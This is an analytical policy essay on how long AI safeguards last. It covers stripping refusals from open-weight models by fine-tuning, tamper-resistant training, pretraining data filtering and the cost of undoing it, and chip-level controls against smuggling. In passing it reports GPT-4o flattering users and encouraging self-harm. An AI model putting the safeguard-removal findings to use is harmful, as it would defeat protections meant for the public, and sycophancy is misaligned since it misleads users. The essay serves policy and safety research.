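There is good reason to think owners of old chips would gain less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Someone limited to small runs would miss much of that gain. But the paper's experiments were small, and its conclusion relies on extrapolating far beyond them to the size of real training runs. Better training data also accounts for part of the progress, and a small developer can train on the output of larger models. Algorithmic progress probably helps a group with a few hundred old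 chips less than a country with a million, but it still helps the smaller group.

How much the growing output matters depends on the harm. If defenders can use the protected chips to counter misuse of the unprotected ones, as they might by finding and fixing software flaws, the shrinking share is the better guide. If the danger is that someone trains a model that can help make a biological weapon, the absolute amount matters more, because the protected chips elsewhere do nothing to stop that training run.

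### Where the formula misleads

A constant retirement rate means that a one-year-old car is as likely to be scrapped as a twenty-year-old one. Real cars are mostly scrapped late in life. If every car lasted exactly 15 years, a rule would reach half of them after about seven years and all of them after 15. The formula instead gives nine years for half of them, and leaves 32% unprotected after 15.

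For AI chips, the same simplification overstates how quickly the unprotected stock disappears. Most chips in use are nearly new, because sales have grown so fast. If each lasted exactly five years, about 95% of the computing power in place when the rule began would still be running two years later, compared with 67% under the formula. Coverage would then be 86%, and the output of the old chips would have grown more than eightfold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, on the grounds that they are too few to change the total much. So if the threefold efficiency gain is right, the 2.5-fold yearly growth is probably an underestimate for the first few years.

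Owners also keep old units longer when a protection makes new ones more expensive or less pleasant to use, which lowers d just when the designer is relying on it. American homeowners did this with R-22 air conditioners, so the refrigerant banks in that equipment lasted longer.

Equipment that leaves one country's stock may enter another's. Selling an old car abroad cleans the air in the country that sells it but moves the exhaust elsewhere. For a harm that crosses borders, such as ozone depletion or a cyberattack, a resale abroad should not count as a retirement. It can make matters worse, because the country with the rule can no longer track the equipment. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes an inability to track existing AI hardware as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

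A worldwide average can also hide a large gap in one place. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (possibly as few as 290,000 or as many as 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total and roughly a third of China's.

Controlling exhaust from 97% of cars is nearly as good as controlling it from all of them, because each car adds only its own pollution. But 97% coverage can be close to worthless against a harm that a few uncovered units can cause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a single smuggling network American prosecutors broke up in 2025 had moved at least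 $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At Nvidia's usual prices, that is between 5,000 and 6,500 chips.

Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. In 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. None of the calculations above include gaming processors in the stock of AI chips, so a rule could cover that entire stock without covering any gaming processors.

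## Safeguards inside an AI model

Someone who downloads a model to run on their own computer also gets any safeguards its developer trained into it. Carmakers similarly install catalytic converters at the factory, and most owners leave them in place. But each truck owner who wants the emission controls removed has to pay for the work, whereas one person can remove a model's safeguards and give copies of the altered model to everyone else.

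### Where the safeguards sit

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns language and facts from a very large body of text. In the second, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples to train the model to behave as a useful assistant.

Refusal training happens in the second stage, after pretraining. The developer shows the model dangerous requests followed by refusals until it declines similar requests, but the facts it learned in pretraining stay in the weights. Unlearning is meant to remove those facts too. The developer trains the finished model to do badly on one subject, such as dangerous virology, while keeping its other abilities. Data filtering removes text on the subject from the training data before pretraining, so the model never learns it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen requests and answers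 with separate filters.

A developer can publish those separate filters alongside an open-weight model, but users can trivially disable them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering all shape the weights themselves, so every copy of the model includes their effects. How long those effects last depends on how much work it takes to undo them by changing the weights.

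### How easily refusals come off

A model's refusals take very little work to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, concludes that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that a few dozen training examples can be enough to remove safeguards and that the work takes minutes.

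*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, and scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly each model then helped with harmful requests. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks.

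Refusals can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can bring out harmful behaviour. A hospital that trains a model to write notes in its house style, for example, might lose some of the refusals without noticing. Deliberate removal weakens refusals much more. In a 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that someone had altered to stop them refusing.

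### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove through tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive it. Inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers have found that the best methods hold for only several hundred steps.

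Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five versions of Meta's Llama model that other researchers had hardened in this or similar ways. They used the weights those researchers had published, and all five failed like the rest. Inventors test the attacks they thought of, so a claim that a safeguard lasts deserves little weight until somebody else has tried to break it.

Hardening can also make a model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left one well-known method out of their comparison because earlier tests had found that it had these effects, and because it was expensive and delicate.

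These methods probably fail because they change how a model uses its knowledge but leave most of the knowledge in place. A little further training then makes it usable again. The same seems to be true of unlearning, which is meant to remove the knowledge itself.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether dangerous knowledge could be kept out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on the same amount of text after documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon had been removed. A search picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in some versions a second program then checked whether each one was really about the subject. The strictest version removed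 everything the search picked out, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, chosen to be harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the team also built harder versions that such tricks could not solve. On one of these, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

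Then the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those added defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Filtering training data has limits that more data or a better filter would not fix. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes into a request. Adding a defence similar to unlearning blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on habits. A model needs precise facts to help with virology, but it can be abusive or willing to help a criminal without learning any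 particular fact.

Results from other teams are mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data, which cut its accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33% relative to a random baseline. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. They also doubt that filtering can separate skills as closely linked as attacking and defending computers. Researchers at Scale AI and several universities studied Evo 2, an open model of DNA whose developers had left dangerous viruses out of its training data. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model and that common techniques can recover it.

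### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In announcing the *Deep Ignorance* result, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Deep Ignorance* itself is more cautious. It calls 10,000 steps of further training "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money.

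Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text to train on. One of their long fine-tuning runs would take about 10 hours on a single H200 chip, which comes to $50 at $5 an hour.

The need for good data may matter more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Nobody has measured how good the data must be for the attack to work.

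Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do. The team trained versions with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are public, then restored nearly all the lost ability. In the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took less than $80 worth of computing. UK AISI, the security institute where several of the researchers work, described the method as selective "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

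Larger models took more computing to restore. The 3-billion-weight model needed 30 to 80 times as much as one with 150 million weights, which is 20 times smaller. Maiwald and colleagues think the computing required could become a real obstacle in much larger models. The evidence from text models is less encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training.

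Two 2026 studies made filtering harder to undo, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one, Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only reduced this to one-thirtieth. The model was slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject, and no worse at other subjects. Undoing the filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which counters the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise it.

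Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered whole documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. In a model with about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The gain was 20-fold in this model but only threefold in their smallest, and general ability hardly suffered. But 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as 16 novels, or 0.01% of the model's training data.

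These methods therefore raise the cost of removing safeguards from almost nothing to a modest sum plus the price of the data. That is a weak barrier where the data is public, as with viral proteins. Where the data is scarce, controlling it could be more effective than hardening the model, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data, the model, or both. The US government ended misfuelling in a similar way, by supervising refineries instead of drivers.

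### Why one removal is enough

Refusals do badly on most of the six questions for judging whether a protection will last. The model works as well without them, and works better for someone it has refused. Refusals annoy users, who are also able to remove them. Hardly anyone loses money when users do so, because no industry sells refusals and the developer has already given the model away.

It is usually hard to tell when someone has removed a model's safeguards, because the altered copy looks like any other file. Researchers are developing marks that would show which model another one came from, but according to Bengio and colleagues, these marks do not yet reliably survive modification. Some removals are public. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A hosting site can take such a model down, which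 would deter casual users but not anyone who had already saved a copy.

Copies of a model also do not wear out, so their retirement rate in the turnover formula is zero. A safer successor can reduce the share of people using the old model, but it does not reduce the number of copies. Only the question of who must keep acting has a favourable answer, because a safeguard in the weights of one model needs no further inspection or funding. But developers have to build safeguards into every new model, as health workers have to vaccinate every new child, and a single capable developer who skips the filtering can make the knowledge available again.

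On the first question, filtering out knowledge does better than refusals, because a model without the knowledge is worse at the task. An attacker has to add the missing knowledge, which costs money and may require expertise. That could deter someone acting alone, but it is much less likely to stop a group, because the group has to pay only once. If the data and training cost $50,000 and a thousand people download the result, the cost is $50 each.

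### Models that stay with their provider

A provider that keeps a model's weights to itself can repair its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

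Providers can also see how customers use a model, close accounts and patch a filter once someone finds a way past it. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks hidden in the material a model reads succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. But the provider still has the model after a successful attack and can change it.

A system-level safeguard on a closed model lasts only as long as the provider wants it to, and a company under pressure from competitors may loosen it without telling anyone. TechInformed reports that in 2026, British and American government testers compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American closed models that had their system-level safeguards switched off. This was a sensible way to measure ability, and it also shows that such safeguards are settings that can be changed.

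Models with private weights still share some weaknesses of open ones. Gomes points out that many providers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet, and that researchers have removed refusals from closed models this way. Attackers could also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model would come without the provider's filters and would probably be more capable than any model available to download.

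A provider's safeguard on an ability also matters less once an open-weight model has the same ability. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Its skill at cyberattacks matched that of a model only four months older. A six-month delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws, but it does little to protect people from a poison recipe.

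Size still makes some open-weight models too expensive for most people to run. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3, although the government testers had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would cost about $140 an hour to rent at $4 a chip. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but a criminal gang easily could, and it could run the model unless something in the chips or the data centre prevented it.

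### The case for publishing weights

The same permanence protects people who depend on a model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a clinic that has downloaded it, raise its price or quietly change how it behaves. The clinic can keep patients' records on its own machines. Researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, as they did when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, and may find flaws that the developer missed or would rather not discuss. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their language when no large company would do it for them.

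Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, makes the argument for countries that cannot train models of their own. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Other countries often have to choose between running a small open-weight model on ordinary servers and sending citizens' data abroad. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people towards services that nobody monitors, so governments would see less of the danger without reducing it much.

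Most of these benefits come from models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, so it hardly matters that anyone can remove their refusals. The decision is harder for the most capable models. Some people judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This is a fair test of a single release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up. Once GLM-5.2 is available, a second model of the same ability adds little risk, and a slightly better one adds only slightly more, so each release makes the next one easier to justify.

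A developer can publish only part of a model, or release it in stages to larger and larger groups. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can remove that part before publishing the model and keep a complete version for users it trusts. Vaccine researchers, for example, could then use the complete version through a provider while everyone else downloaded the reduced one.

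Whichever it chooses, the developer has to test what the model can do after an attacker has modified it, because published copies cannot be fixed later. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. That test could cover only the methods and data available in 2025, and the copies will still be in use when people have better methods and data.

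## Safeguards in AI chips and data centres

Nobody can recall the copies of a model, but they need chips to run, and inspectors can find and count chips, unlike files. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or in its startup code, that lets someone check or limit where or how the owner uses the chip. Like a catalytic converter, it mostly benefits people other than the owner.

The United States wants such functions mainly to catch smugglers. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include a requirement to track exported AI chips in the annual defence bill. Researchers have proposed going much further, with chips that could enforce limits on how developers train models.

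### What a chip can prove or block

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the chip holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not produce them. At start-up the chip loads only firmware with a valid signature. Some chips also reject versions older than the last approved one, so an owner can't reinstall one with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that this protection does not fully withstand physical attacks on the chip.

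Attestation is a way to verify a chip's identity and firmware. Each chip leaves the factory with its own secret key. A checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a digital fingerprint of its firmware. The checker compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's list. The random number stops an owner from replaying an old answer. A valid answer identifies the chip and its firmware, but not which model the chip is running or for whom.

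The same signed answer can show roughly where a chip is, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

distance to the chip ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer back in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fibre. An owner can slow the answer down, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make a smuggled chip appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a computer there. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, concludes that this method is hard to fool and precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification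 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

A chip could also require a licence, a short signed file that names the chip and gives an expiry date. The chip checks the licence itself, without an internet connection, so a military base could bring in new licences on a memory stick. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. With 90-day licences, a chip stolen at a random moment would work for another 45 days on average. Shorter licences would reduce that time but make it more likely that a late licence would stop an honest owner's machines, as faulty sensors have stopped diesel trucks. Gomes therefore suggests that a chip that misses a check-in should lose some of its abilities instead of shutting down.

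The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne describe in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. It would add a second, much simpler computer, called a guarantee processor, to monitor what the AI chip does and check it against a set of rules. If two countries agreed to limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, the guarantee processors in thousands of chips could add up their counts and report only that the total stayed under the limit, which would keep the model's design secret.

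Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor where data enters and leaves the chip. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so a processor in that position could check the work without trusting the AI chip. A sealed enclosure protects both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If the aim is only to check what an owner has already done, the seal must show if someone has broken it. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone opens it, because otherwise the owner could make the promise and then remove the guarantee processor.

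### What is on sale and what is only a design

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Built into leading AI chips | Physical attacks |
| Attestation | On sale for Nvidia's two newest chip families | Older chips remain in use |
| Location from signal delay | In Nvidia's monitoring software | The owner has to install the software |
| Expiring licences | Proposed | Whoever holds the signing key could stop every chip |
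| FlexHEG | Design, with a prototype of one part | Needs years of work and chipmakers' help |

NVIDIA describes its Fleet Intelligence service as software that customers install on their servers to monitor their chips and confirm that nobody has altered them, a check called attestation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service assesses chips' location from signal delays and other data the servers send. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the service can monitor the older Hopper chips but can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 dealt in H100s and H200s, both Hopper chips.

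On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, so that US export officials can audit where the chips are. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025.

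A guarantee processor inside the AI chip would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If designers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. New firmware could arrive sooner but would rely on the security already in the chip. Adding a separate guarantee processor to existing machines would take longer than new firmware but less time than changing the chip, and an attacker could detach it more easily than one inside the chip.

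### How many chips smugglers move, and how to find them

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was improving its safeguards.

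*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to infer how much more smuggling took place. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a report on tracking chips from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that the total depends heavily on whether investigators have missed half of the trade or nine-tenths of it.

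Smuggling is hard to catch because chip designers often sell to server makers, who sell to distributors, who sell to resellers, and any of these companies can send the chips somewhere else. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has very limited resources.

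CSET's researchers compared several ways to locate a chip, including physical inspections, chips sent in by post, video calls, inventory software, GPS and signal delay. They found that only physical inspections and signal delay were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. In every scenario, signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

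Feldgoise still says that signal delay has serious limitations and recommends inspections as a follow-up. Suppose a country has 20,000 monitored chips, and in one month 200 stop responding because of faults or repairs and another 400 because smugglers took them. The software cannot distinguish the two groups, but it cuts the number of chips inspectors need to look for from 20,000 to 600.

Neither method catches a company that leaves the chips where they are and rents them to a banned customer over the internet. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules meant to close this gap. Martin reports that companies now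 need a licence to send advanced chips to any of those three countries, or to Indonesia or Brazil.

### Are chips like refrigerants and petrol?

Gomes argues that governments do not need to replace old chips to make hardware safeguards work. He points out that the Montreal Protocol and the phase-out of leaded petrol both allowed transitions lasting years while holding new production to stricter standards. If every new AI chip supports attestation, the share of computing without it will shrink as new chips come into use.

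He is right about the share, because AI chips turn over so fast that a function in every new one would cover about 90% of computing power within two years. But the comparison leaves out that governments also restricted what the old equipment ran on, by cutting the lead in petrol and the supply of CFCs. Old AI chips need only electricity and software. Nvidia could make chips without the safeguard less convenient by no longer updating their software, but owners could keep using the versions they have. A few thousand old chips could also be enough to do serious harm, unlike a few thousand old cars.

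An AI chip calculates just as well without a location check, so the owner loses nothing by removing it. With a licence or a FlexHEG enclosure, however, a chip that had lost its safeguard would slow down or stop. The owner would pay for the safeguard and put up with its false alarms. Petrie and Aarne treat a cost increase of 1% to 2% as acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% if governments strongly support the idea. On a $10 billion data centre, a 2% increase is $200 million.

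Location checks also need staff to run the servers that send the signals, keep a register of which buyer has which chip, and investigate chips that stop responding. Removing a check is easier to detect than using the diesel "delete" software, because a chip that stops responding appears on a list, but the list is useful only if the agency has staff to read it.

The hardest question is who would lose money if the feature went away. Large refiners defended the lead limits because, without them, rivals who had not paid for new equipment would have undercut them. Nvidia gets paid when it sells a chip, whether or not a reseller later ships it to China, so smuggling does it little harm apart from political trouble. Once Nvidia has built a location check, it may want the same rule to apply to AMD, its main American rival. But Nvidia dominates the market, so it has less reason to worry about being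 undercut than the refiners did.

Gomes proposes to give manufacturers a stake in the safeguard through access to markets. Governments would let companies sell chips more widely if the chips had the safeguard, and one international standard would cost manufacturers less than several national ones. Some evidence suggests that buyers would respond. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells AI servers in Malaysia, told Martin he worries that the new rules are "vilifying an entire region", but said the company would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped customers get approval.

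This kind of stake lasts only as long as the export controls behind it. If a later government lets anyone buy the chips, the safeguard no longer earns its owner anything. Export rules can change quickly. Gomes describes a US rule from January 2025 that capped computing power for each country and offered easier terms to approved data centres. The government withdrew it that May. By contrast, refiners' new equipment would have kept its value in a market without lead, whoever was president.

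The trade rules also work differently. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost more as membership grew, but a country that dislikes American safeguards can look to Huawei for chips, and tighter restrictions on American chips make Huawei's more attractive. Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient, so for now switching is more a threat than a practical alternative.

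The most promising defenders of safeguards in AI chips may be customers who want attestation for their own security. A bank that rents chips in someone else's data centre would like proof that nobody has altered the firmware, and it would object if the chips could no longer provide that proof, whatever happened to export controls. A designer could therefore attach public safeguards to a security feature that customers already want. Something similar happened with cars, where emission limits encouraged the use of engine computers and carmakers came to depend on them.

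### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered high-performance AI chips and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law, instead of the original six months, to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad.

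The committee's text gives the department a wide choice of mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that any one of about four kinds would be enough, including on-site audits and location checks by signal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) also lists company attestations. These are a company's own statements about where its chips are, not cryptographic attestations, so they are only as reliable as the company making them.

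Rehman mainly criticises the bill for requiring "periodic" rather than random audits. If a tenth of a site's chips are missing and an inspector checks 50 at random, there is only about a 1 in 200 chance that all 50 will be there (0.9^50). But an owner who knows the audit date can bring the missing chips back for the day, or move chips that should not be there to another building.

The bill also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. A strict reading could limit the rule to 2026 methods while manufacturers release new chips every year or two. The American acid rain programme failed in a similar way.

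The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

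Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But IAPS also found that a software version would be feasible and relatively cheap, and Nvidia now plans to require some customers to use such software. The industry's word "untested" is fairer than "infeasible", because no one has yet shown how well these checks work against smugglers who know about them and have a few hundred million dollars' worth of chips to protect.

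The bill's prospects improved sharply in the autumn. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the defence bill, along with two other export-control measures. One of those two would bar companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the final text, which was still unpublished on 4 December.

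According to Faisal, the bill directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. The department could therefore comply by choosing inventory monitoring, even though CSET's researchers judged inventory tools insecure. The EPA's refrigerant limits for supermarkets had the same weakness, because Congress had left the agency to set them.

Nvidia's change of position may not last either. In 2025 it successfully lobbied to keep a similar bill out of the defence package. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks asked Huang how a company that had spent $5 million fighting the bill could now support it, and Huang did not recall the comment in question. Nvidia had announced its new tracking requirement three days earlier, while Congress was investigating its dealings with a Singapore company. Political pressure worked quickly, but Nvidia has not yet spent much that it would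 lose by reversing its position if the pressure ended.

### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried to put a safeguard into a chip before. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy between two agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen in. The government wanted people to have strong encryption without losing its ability to investigate criminals.

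Use of the chip was voluntary, and buyers gained nothing from the government having a copy of the key. Free encryption software that gave the government no key had been available since 1991. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not check it for flaws. Civil liberties groups and technology companies campaigned against the chip, and the government became the main buyer of the phones that used it.

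In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip without giving the police access. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip and let the police recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze could try random blocks until one passed, which took 42 minutes on average, and the police could not recover the key from that block. By 1996 the Clipper chip had been abandoned.

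The chip's history bears on Gomes's proposal to trade safeguards for market access. At the time, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but eased the limits for products that gave the government access. Foreign customers still did not want phones whose keys the US government held. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the limits, so the incentive would have disappeared even if the chip had survived.

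A safeguard in AI chips would have some advantages over the Clipper chip. Nobody can download a free substitute for an H100, and a location check reveals nothing about what the chip's owner is saying or computing. A law would also make the safeguard compulsory for exported chips. But the Clipper chip still shows the risk of making a product that customers abroad see as working for another government.

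### Security, privacy and trust

In 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer cited the Clipper chip in arguing against kill switches, warning that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers something to attack. This objection is strong against expiring licences. Anyone who stole the key that signs them could give smuggled chips unlimited licences, and a government that controlled the key could shut down a foreign country's hospitals along with its weapons laboratories. The objection is much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location, because a thief who broke it would learn where some chips were but could not disable them.

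FlexHEG's designers try to answer it by dividing control. The chips would accept a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it. If a change needed five signatures out of seven, a thief would have to steal five keys, and no government could tighten or abolish the rules alone. This would also make the safeguard harder to repeal than an ordinary statute, but any mistake the seven made would be equally hard to correct.

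Privacy objections concern the data sent out of the data centre, such as how many chips a company has and how heavily it uses them, which competitors would like to know. NVIDIA says that its monitoring software is open source and that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Customers can read the software to see what it sends, but they cannot read the closed firmware underneath. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that firmware on a proprietary chip would be harder to audit than a separate, open guarantee processor.

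Trust is the hardest problem to solve with engineering. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it was selling there. The next month, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cited a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments. Buyers now have some reason to doubt assurances about what is inside the products they are sold. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected when lawmakers moved to add the export measures to the defence bill. A published check that buyers can inspect is better for trust than a hidden tracker, and it may deter more smuggling because smugglers know about it.

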